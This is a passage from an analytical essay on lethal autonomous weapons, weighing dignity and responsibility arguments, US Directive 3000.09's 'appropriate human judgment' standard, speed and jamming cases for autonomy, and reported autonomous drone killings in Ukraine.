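Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in a paper also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory, and argue that if sending soldiers would be permissible, sending machines that are likely to kill fewer civilians is consistent with respect. Sparrow's argument also relies on convention, so much of it would no longer hold if the public grew used to such weapons, as it has to cruise missiles.

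Critics often cite landmines alongside artillery, but mines support their case less. The ICRC classes mines that their victims set off as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and most states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. The campaigners want to draw much the same line between people and objects. However, states banned anti-personnel mines chiefly because they killed civilians indiscriminately, so the ban is a better precedent for the legal argument than for the dignity one.

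The dignity argument also fits poorly with its supporters' call for a ban on weapons that target people. That ban would still allow a drone that hunts tanks, even though it kills their crews without any human deciding on those particular deaths. Stop Killer Robots could answer that the drone's sensors classify a vehicle and never process a person. That would explain an objection to turning people into data, but the argument's first premise concerns who decides to take a life, and the crew's lives count as much as anyone's. Confirmation would satisfy the dignity argument only if the officer giving it had to consider the person being targeted. An officer who approves a name on a list after seeing only a score can understand what a life is worth but has had no occasion to think about it.

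### The responsibility argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no error. It acts for reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, that would not excuse a human. Sparrow asked whom a court should try for the bombing.

1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
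2. If a weapon really makes its own choices, its programmers cannot fairly answer for them, because they could neither control nor predict them.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for them either, because the commander did not control them.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them, because nothing done to it would count as punishment.
5. Therefore nobody can, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but cannot be held responsible themselves. Blaming the officer anyway would make someone answerable for the deaths, but it would punish that person for something they could not control.

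Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. He accepted that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is answerable for the results, just as for a shell that lands off target. By that reasoning, an officer would be answerable for using a Harpy and probably most drones in use today. In *Robots and respect* he acknowledged that the argument was controversial and probably depended on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some planned weapons seemed to have no agency at all. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

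A more practical version of the argument relies on criminal law and needs no theory of machine choice. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Flying without a link to its operators, it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. International criminal law generally requires intent, and the operators had selected a category of target but no particular victim. A commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted.

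The usual reply, that commanders are already responsible, covers only some cases. Command responsibility, in the strict sense, makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so this doctrine helps only where a soldier has committed one. Commanders could also be held liable for the decision to launch. That works well when the launch was plainly reckless, but less well when the commander took reasonable care and the weapon behaved unexpectedly.

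The Zaporizhzhia deaths do not clearly show such a gap. If the petrol station was a civilian object, the people who chose it as a target broke the law before the drone took off, and a court could try them for that. The drone also appears to have hit a building on the way, which can happen to a human pilot too. A confirmation requirement would still have made it simpler to assign blame. If the law required a person to approve every attack, launching a drone with no link and no approved target would itself be an offence, and a prosecutor would not have to prove what anyone intended at the moment of the explosion.

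In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest another remedy, that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This "blank check" reduces the unfairness, since the person has volunteered. It would give bereaved families someone to hold to account, but a general who volunteered may still have had no influence over a particular death.

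Confirmation can produce the same mismatch lower down the ranks. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had little control over it. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The officer with the ranked list could easily be blamed this way. If the software picks the wrong building, the record will show that the officer approved the strike, and investigators may look no further.

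Campaigners reply that they never asked for someone to approve attacks in name only. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, which includes understanding how the system works. This is a good reply, but it changes what the responsibility argument can support, because a signature alone identifies someone to punish without making the punishment fair. Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007. He thought human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but asked whether a fighter pilot who relies on an AI's picture of the battle can still answer for a strike when that picture is wrong.

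### Why most holders accept missile defence

The campaigners are not trying to abolish automatic defences such as the Phalanx and Iron Dome. Human Rights Watch lists both as existing systems with limited targets and settings, and says a treaty should focus its bans and rules on the most problematic weapons. The ICRC notes that warships' anti-missile systems generally work in controlled environments against clearly defined military objects. The usual reason given for making these defences automatic is that an incoming missile leaves too little time to ask a person for confirmation.

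Lack of time is a poor basis for an exception, because it would apply to far more than missiles. An infantry squad under drone attack and a tank crew that meets another tank at a street corner also have only seconds. If lack of time alone excused a force from confirming attacks, each faster weapon would justify another exception, and the rule would stop applying in the fighting where its supporters most want it.

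The arguments for confirmation provide a better basis for exempting defences against uncrewed missiles, rockets and drones. An incoming missile is military by nature and will still be so when the interceptor reaches it, so a commander can judge the attack in advance, including the risk that debris will fall on a street. Nobody is aboard, so no machine is choosing a person to kill. The defence also does one narrow and well-understood thing, so whoever switches it on can fairly be held responsible for it. The exception is therefore principled, and would be even if the operator had a full minute to decide.

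Crewed aircraft are a harder case than missiles, and many air defences can shoot down both. The ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature also includes fighter jets, tanks and warships, which usually have people inside. Automatic fire at these targets is compatible with the legal argument, since a fighter jet remains a military object between launch and impact. But it conflicts with the dignity argument, because a pilot killed by a defence in automatic mode dies without any human having decided on that death. Anyone who relies on the dignity argument should want a person to confirm every shot at a crewed aircraft, tank or ship whenever there is time, which goes well beyond what the ICRC or the campaigners have proposed.

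## The case for human judgement without a person confirming every attack

US policy requires people to exercise judgement over the use of force, but except for nuclear weapons, it does not require a person to confirm every attack. People can exercise that judgement early, when they choose the weapon, the area, the hours and the class of target. The weapon may then select particular targets by itself. On this view, the crew of the tank-hunting drone can exercise all the required judgement before the drone takes off.

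The main statement of the view is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's Ministry of Defence has a similar standard of "appropriate human oversight", and NATO has one of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### What the directive requires

The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal definition. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control of the weapon, which can operate autonomously once those decisions are made. The phrase is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates, as US diplomats explained in 2016, according to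 Just Security.

The rest of the directive partly explains what the phrase requires. Engineers must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the requirements do not guarantee the lowest possible risk.

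Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that it allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that plans for testing exist. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials look for results instead of plans. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures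 later change substantially, it must go through both reviews again.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from these reviews only if they have no mode designed for autonomous operation. It exempts operator-supervised weapons used to defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles, or uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, but the directive does not rule out equipment with people aboard. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons at all.

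When military need is urgent, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The judgement standard and the testing rules still apply after a waiver, and a separate paragraph still requires a legal review. Congress has since passed a provision titled "Notification of waivers", listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

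### The loop requirement that does not exist

People often describe the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as requiring a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the office that rewrote the directive, calls this a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* and says the drafters left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose. CSIS had also noted that the 2012 version did not require one.

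Horowitz uses four weapons to show what the directive requires instead. With the Phalanx, a commander authorises the ship's defence, and a sailor switches the gun to automatic when there are too many threats to handle by hand. A future air-to-air missile might use image recognition to find an enemy aircraft, and the pilot could not call it back. Horowitz argues that a commander would still have authorised the use of force and a pilot would have launched the missile, as with today's radar-guided missiles. The third weapon is an uncrewed aircraft sent into a war zone to find and shoot down enemy bombers, and the commander who approved the mission would be accountable. Horowitz considers the fourth, an autonomous tank, so hard to build and test that it would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission.

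A person exercises judgement in every case, and Horowitz is right that somebody is accountable each time. But the person exercising judgement knows less about what the weapon will hit with the missile than with the Phalanx, and less still with the uncrewed aircraft. The sailor can see the threat and turn the gun off. The pilot who fires a missile at least knows which part of the sky it is heading into. The commander of the uncrewed aircraft might approve a mission in the morning and learn in the afternoon what it shot down.

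US officials have contradicted one another on whether a human is always in the loop. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a government symposium he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. In June 2026 the Defense Department official who told NOTUS that the directive keeps an operator in the loop also said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

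Horowitz's explanation may reconcile the two. Some officials use "the loop" to mean the whole operation, in which someone always approves the mission and sends the forces. Others use it to mean the moment of firing. The 2026 statement is true in the first sense, but it would also be true of a Harpy, which hunts for radars hours after its crew launches it. In the second sense, the statement is wrong about the directive. A voter or senator who heard it would reasonably assume that a person approves each strike.

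The confusion has had the opposite effect inside the Pentagon, where some leaders treated the senior review as a barrier to building autonomous systems at all, according to Lawfare. Horowitz recalls that many colleagues believed the directive banned them. He suggests talking about human responsibility for the use of force instead of loops. Nuclear weapons are the exception, and they show that the Pentagon can write an explicit requirement when it wants one. Its 2022 nuclear review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

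### Arguments for judging early

A single confirmation rule would have to cover very different machines. An underwater drone that hunts sea mines often works out of radio contact, because seawater absorbs most radio signals. Mines have nobody inside them, and when the drone makes a mistake, it usually wastes an explosive charge on a rock. A bomber over a city can kill dozens of people if its crew targets the wrong building. A rule strict enough to protect those people would stop the drone from doing its job, and loosening the rule to let the drone work would leave them with little protection.

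This is a convincing argument against one rule for everything, but it doesn't show that the law should rely on an undefined word. A treaty could set separate rules for mines, vehicles and people, or for open sea and towns, as the ICRC's proposals roughly do. Supporters of the directive must also argue that no list of categories could keep up with the weapons and the places where armies use them. That may be true of the details, but it is less obviously true of a few broad distinctions, such as whether a weapon may select people as targets.

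The second argument is that the moment before firing can be the worst time to ask for careful judgement. A staff with a day to plan can consult lawyers, study when the roads are busy, look up how the weapon performed in tests and disagree with each other. A sergeant with eight seconds can do none of this. Ramos confirmed his mistaken attack twenty hours into a firefight, with smoke drifting up the ridge and several of the force already wounded.

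A planner decides whether rocket launchers in a certain valley are worth attacking tonight, given the harm that attacks there would probably cause. A sergeant at the scene judges whether the object ahead is a launcher and who is standing next to it. Extra planning time improves the planner's decision but does little for the sergeant's, which depends on information that does not exist during planning. Early judgement is therefore enough on its own only where the planner can predict what the sergeant would find.

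Horowitz accepts something close to this. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how autonomous weapons could work without weakening human accountability. He finds it easier to imagine software that reliably targets enemy ships or planes than software that judges whether a particular person is a combatant. Ramos disagrees with him about policy but would trust autonomous weapons in much the same places. He wants a human to authorise every killing in close ground combat, and he contrasts the orderly sky with a street full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and civilians.

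A third argument is that the law binds people whatever tool they use. The directive places duties of care on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, and the official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility rests with them and "not within the software itself". This is right, and it means they cannot escape responsibility by blaming the machine, but it does not show that they can fulfil their legal duties. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit is still bound by the rules on distinction and proportionality, which may forbid launching it.

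### Ten minutes and two days

How far in advance a person can judge an attack depends on what they can know when they make the judgement. Suppose a commander relies on the same approval for two missions to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers. Each uses a loitering weapon that carries one warhead and chooses its own target. On the first mission, the weapon searches one square kilometre of farmland for ten minutes. On the second, it searches 1,000 square kilometres, an area somewhat larger than Berlin, for two days. The second mission assumes a future weapon, because two days is far longer than the Harpy, an existing loitering weapon, can fly.

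| What the commander needs to know | 1 square kilometre, 10 minutes | 1,000 square kilometres, 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Are there launchers? | Yes, if a surveillance drone has just seen them | Probably, somewhere |
| Who lives there? | Can count the houses and see who is outdoors | Can estimate population and traffic by district |
| Who will be near the target? | Can make a good guess from the latest video | Cannot know, because the target itself is unknown |
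| Where are friendly troops? | Can check before launch | Has to predict two days of movement |
| Is the harm proportionate? | Can weigh a particular launcher against the houses beside it | Can only set general limits, such as no strikes near buildings |
| What might change? | A car may drive in, or a crew may surrender | Both, many times over, and the front may move or a ceasefire begin |

Even the small mission carries some risk. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a square kilometre in 72 seconds, so a family that was out of sight at launch could be beside the launcher when the weapon strikes. The commander can reduce this risk by watching the road or waiting until it is quiet, but on the large mission there are too many roads to watch.

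The chance of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of vehicles the weapon examines. Suppose that its software mistakes one in 10,000 ordinary vehicles for a launcher, that these mistakes are independent, and that the real launchers have driven away by the time the weapon arrives. If it examines 20 vehicles on the small mission, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 0.2 per cent. If it examines 50,000 on the large one, the chance is over 99 per cent. The second figure would be lower if real launchers were present, because the weapon might find one of those first. These figures are invented, but they show why judging the risk of a mission requires knowing how many things the weapon will examine as well as its error rate in testing.

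The size of the area and the duration of the operation matter less over open ocean than over farmland. The risk depends on how many things in the area could be mistaken for the target, how many civilians could come near it, and how quickly either number can change.

Under the directive, one pair of senior reviews could cover both missions, because the officials approve a type of weapon and leave its individual uses to commanders. The list of changes that require a new review does not include a larger search area or a longer flight. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that moving from a field to a region with towns substantially changes the weapon's environment or mission, but the directive does not require that reading.

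The directive's rule on time and area does not distinguish between the missions either, because it only requires the weapon to stay within the limits the commander intended and sets no maximum for those limits. A weapon that searches 1,000 square kilometres for two days complies if the commander intended a search of that size and length.

The directive also requires commanders to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. On the ICRC's interpretation, this means making sure, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it could make would be lawful. The directive leaves the commander to judge whether an order meets that test. A commander might meet it for the farmland, but it is hard to see how one could for the larger area unless the weapon almost never confuses a launcher with a farm truck and has strict instructions to stay away from people.

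### Does "appropriate" have a minimum?

The example supports the critics' main complaint, that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human involvement. The directive does not state how long after activation a strike may come, or how much the person who authorised it must know. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons, and wrote that it kept the basic structure and substance of the 2012 version.

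Defenders can answer that the law of war sets the minimum. Horowitz points out that a weapon nobody could use lawfully would fail the legal review. He also describes the directive's requirements as a collection of rules that every weapon already has to meet, and the senior reviews as a simple checklist. His description is meant to reassure military services that worry about red tape, but it also supports much of what the critics say. If the directive mostly restates existing duties, it adds senior scrutiny but requires no more human involvement than the law already does. Lawyers disagree about how much the law requires, especially for a strike hours after launch.

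Vague standards can work well elsewhere. Drivers owe other people "reasonable care", and the phrase is usable because courts have spent generations deciding what counts and publishing their reasons. The Pentagon's standard has no such public record. Few weapons may have reached the senior review. The directive does not cover laboratory work and field experiments, and Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision that even the most advanced autonomous weapons were still at that stage. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process or would go through it.

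Publishing a list of reviewed weapons would help adversaries prepare for them, but the Pentagon could still publish some of its reasoning without naming a weapon. For instance, it could say whether reviewers have ever rejected one because it would search for targets for too long or over too wide an area. Without such information, outsiders cannot judge how demanding the standard is. Members of Congress are better placed to judge, because the Pentagon must report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

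### The order to rewrite the directive

A new version of the directive could settle some of this. President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and war. It orders a new version within 90 days and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The update should keep pace with AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

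The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment", so it neither protects the phrase nor calls for the Pentagon to drop it. It does require AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that searches for two days without a radio link would have trouble meeting a strict reading of this requirement, but the words "as needed" leave the Pentagon room for a looser one.

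Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary about the revision in June. Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy might manipulate autonomous weapons to kill friendly troops or civilians, and what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

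The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, treated the update as still to come. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued it, so its effect on the judgement standard, the reviews and the exemptions is unknown. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some legislators may learn of a new version before the public does. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within the same 90 days.

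The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. A memo of 30 November sets out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent reports deadlines for choosing a commander, careers in robotics and talks with Congress about buying powers, but none for a revised directive.

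## The case for weapons that fire without waiting for a person

Some engineers and officers go further than the Pentagon's directive and argue that waiting for a person can do more harm than good. Requiring confirmation saves lives when someone stops a mistaken attack, but it can lead to deaths when the delay lets an enemy missile through, when jamming cuts the person's radio link, or when the person makes a worse decision than the machine would have.

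The Pentagon already treats delay as a risk in counter-drone defense. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a 5 November memo to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction".

### Seconds to stop a missile

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. If the radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile is at 5 metres, the radar horizon is about 28 kilometres away (roughly 4.12 × (√20 + √5)). A subsonic missile travelling at about 300 metres a second would reach the ship about 93 seconds after crossing that horizon. Supersonic missiles travel at roughly 800 to 1,600 metres a second, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*.

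The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because an interceptor needs time to reach the missile. The Sea Sparrow, a defensive missile that NATO ships carry, takes 25 seconds to reach a target 6.5 kilometres away and 6 seconds to reach one 1.5 kilometres away, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). The Phalanx gun has a range of only about 3.2 kilometres.

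| Speed of incoming missile | Time from horizon to ship | Time to decide on a Sea Sparrow shot that hits at 6.5 km | Time to decide on one that hits at 1.5 km | Time within Phalanx range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 93 seconds | 47 seconds | 82 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 800 metres a second | 35 seconds | 2 seconds | 27 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1,600 metres a second | 18 seconds | None | 11 seconds | 2 seconds |

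These are upper limits because they assume the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. A captain would also want time for a second shot if the first missed.

Confirming an attack takes longer than the quarter of a second or so people need to press a button after a light comes on. A sailor has to notice the radar track, compare its speed, course and identification signal with everything else in the area, and decide. If this took 15 seconds, the sailor could confirm either Sea Sparrow shot at the slowest missile, but only the close-range shot at the 800-metre-a-second one, and no shot at the fastest. If the sailor started the checks only once a missile was within Phalanx range, they would finish too late whatever its speed. If four missiles came at once, one person would have to do the checks four times.

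Navies automate their last line of defence, as Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article. In January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down, according to GunMag Warehouse's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense*. A subsonic missile covers a mile in about five seconds. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby with nobody at the controls, killing 37 sailors, according to *Just when you thought the CIWS was Exocet-only* (2014) on the naval blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

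The speed argument is convincing for the last few seconds of a ship's defence. It is weaker against a single subsonic missile that the crew detects early, because a person may have time to confirm the first shot. It is also hard to apply to attacks on people. An infantry patrol that meets armed men at a street corner may have only two seconds, but it needs to know who the men are and whether they are surrendering. A machine can react sooner than the patrol without being any better at judging either question.

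In many land battles, the time available for a human decision also depends on what both sides have chosen to automate. Suppose two armoured vehicles meet and each crew takes three seconds to confirm a shot. If one side stops requiring confirmation, it fires first. If both stop, that advantage disappears, but each side now makes mistakes that a person might have caught. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that swarms which attack without approval would push opponents to automate their own defences, raising the risk of rapid escalation. Both sides might do better under a shared rule requiring confirmation, but each would have to trust the other not to change a software setting that inspectors could easily miss. An anti-ship missile, by contrast, arrives just as fast whether or not the defender uses automation.

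### When the radio link fails

Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio while watching video from the drone's camera, and jammers drown out both signals. Portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones cover much wider areas, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Hills and buildings can also block the signals, and Ukraine's own jamming often disrupts its drones.

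A drone that loses its link to its operator must either abort or finish the attack alone. If the law required a person to be able to approve or cancel a strike until the last moment, the drone would have to abort, and an army could protect a tank by parking a jammer beside it. Jamming is the main reason the war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards autonomy.

The usual solution is last-mile guidance, in which software flies the final approach to a target a person has chosen. With the VGI-9, a module that many Ukrainian drones carry, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks the drone onto it. The software then tracks the target and steers. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres of jamming in about 11 seconds, so it may fly without pilot control for no longer than that.

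The military benefit seems to be large. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so Ukrainian forces can use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from research based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. Some of the gain comes from helping inexperienced pilots rather than from overcoming jamming, since highly skilled pilots reach 30–50 per cent without autonomous navigation. The figures don't show how often drones hit something they should not have attacked.

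Russia uses similar guidance on a large scale. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that originally cost about $300. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone. After the operator locks onto a target, the Molniya can finish the attack without a communications link. Its software tracks contrast and movement and does not recognise types of object, so if the lock slipped from a military lorry to a passing car, the software would probably not detect the mistake.

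With last-mile guidance, a person still chooses the target. The main risk is that a soldier surrenders or a civilian walks up to the vehicle in the final seconds. When a drone hunts freely, as the tank-hunting drone does, nobody has looked at the target. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack alone, but a weaker reason to let it start one.

Armies also have ways to keep a person involved despite jamming. A fibre-optic cable can carry the pilot's signals, although Bondar notes that it adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance. The VGI-9 has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, so the pilot can take over again on the far side. Planners can choose a fixed target, such as a fuel depot, before launch.

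None of these methods works well against a mobile rocket launcher deep inside a large jammed area. Planners don't know where it will be, a cable may not reach that far, and the pilot cannot lock on from outside the jamming. An army that requires a person to confirm the target may be unable to strike the launcher, which may then fire on a town. This is the strongest case for letting a drone search for and attack targets on its own, although the army would still have to predict what else the drone might find.

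### What the reports of autonomous killing establish

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) attributes the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He described a single test about two years earlier, near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode", with no radio link or video, and searched for anything to attack. Crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

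There is good evidence that a named industry figure made this claim, but not that the killings happened. According to Small Wars Journal, Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy's company makes drones, which gives him an interest in their reputation. Even if the test happened as he described, a later flight over a heavily contested part of the front could not show for certain what had killed the soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats at least two deaths as fact, which is more than this evidence supports.

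Ukraine bans drones from making the final decision to attack a person, although officials said the government was discussing looser rules with manufacturers. Ukrainian soldiers still say that humans decide whether to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026).

The deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 are much better documented. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that the Russian drones were autonomous. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian experts said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of target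 the drone had learned to recognise.

Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from the newspaper's photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Most of the other technical evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

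If that drone was built like the others, nobody could have confirmed or stopped its attack after launch. But people had chosen the petrol station as its target, and the drone hit a building before it reached the propane tanks. A navigation failure therefore seems to have caused the deaths, and there is no sign that the software selected the victims as targets.

It is also uncertain whether this was the first such case. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who wrote the report on Russian drones, called it the first documented instance of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Her April report had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties, but "casualties" can include people who were only injured.

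### The planned US command for autonomous warfare

The United States is also preparing to use many more drones. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent, the Pentagon aims to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, with an October deadline for initial operations. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo setting these dates says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no new law.

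The command's approved mission is to work with industry to quickly build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't mention removing human approval, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still applies. A pilot can fly an unmanned system by remote control, so we can't tell from the command's name how many of its drones would choose their own targets. Buying many drones will still add to the pressure for autonomy, because it is hard to train and protect a pilot for each one.

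### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

1. Soldiers sometimes break the law because they are frightened, angry or exhausted.
2. A robot feels none of these things and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of the target.
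3. Engineers can build legal limits into its software and block any shot that would break them.
4. Robots could therefore come to commit fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers in the same situations.

Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. The survey is good evidence that people behave badly in war, which supports the first step of his argument. It doesn't show that a machine can tell a fighter from a frightened civilian, and Arkin did not claim that existing robots could. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet the standards of international law.

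Much of the benefit in the second step comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and a person can still make the decision from a safe place. A pilot there can also let a drone get close, wait for a better view and risk losing the drone. Many pilots in Ukraine are not safe, since CSIS lists detection and counterattack among the pressures on them, but moving them further back or giving them more rest might help while leaving the decision with them.

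Emotions can also restrain soldiers, some of whom refuse unlawful orders out of pity or disgust. A robot would carry out a massacre if its government set the software to allow it. The legal limits in the third step protect civilians only if the people controlling the robot want them to.

Arkin's legal software could also work alongside a person, with either able to stop an attack. Suppose the software wrongly approves 2 per cent of attacks on civilians and a person wrongly approves 5 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 0.1 per cent. But the gain would be smaller, because smoke that confuses a camera also confuses anyone watching its video. Requiring both to approve would also reject more lawful targets. Even so, Arkin's argument is as good a reason for giving the software a veto as for taking away the person's.

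### Testing people and machines on the same targets

Researchers could test Arkin's claim by showing the same scenes to soldiers, software, and soldiers assisted by software. The scenes would need to include enemy decoys, wounded fighters, people surrendering, and civilians carrying tools. Independent investigators would establish the right answer for each scene. Some of the soldiers should be tired and under pressure, since Arkin's argument depends on how people behave in those conditions.

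The researchers would have to count wrongful attacks and missed lawful targets separately, because a machine that never fired would make no wrongful attacks. They would also need many scenes. If soldiers wrongly attacked in 2 per cent of scenes and software in 1 per cent, a standard test would need about 2,300 scenes per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that software makes fewer than one error in 1,000 scenes would take about 3,000 scenes without an error. The researchers would also have to repeat the tests, because CSIS reports that developers have to keep retraining recognition software as enemies change their camouflage and decoys.

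To assess the speed and jamming arguments, we need to know how many lawful attacks fail because a person must confirm them, and what happens afterwards. Suppose an army requires a person to confirm each of 1,000 proposed attacks. Reviewers stop eight mistaken ones, but delays and lost links cause 50 lawful ones to fail. Confirmation is probably still worth requiring if the 50 targets were empty supply trucks, but perhaps not if they were launchers about to fire rockets at a city.

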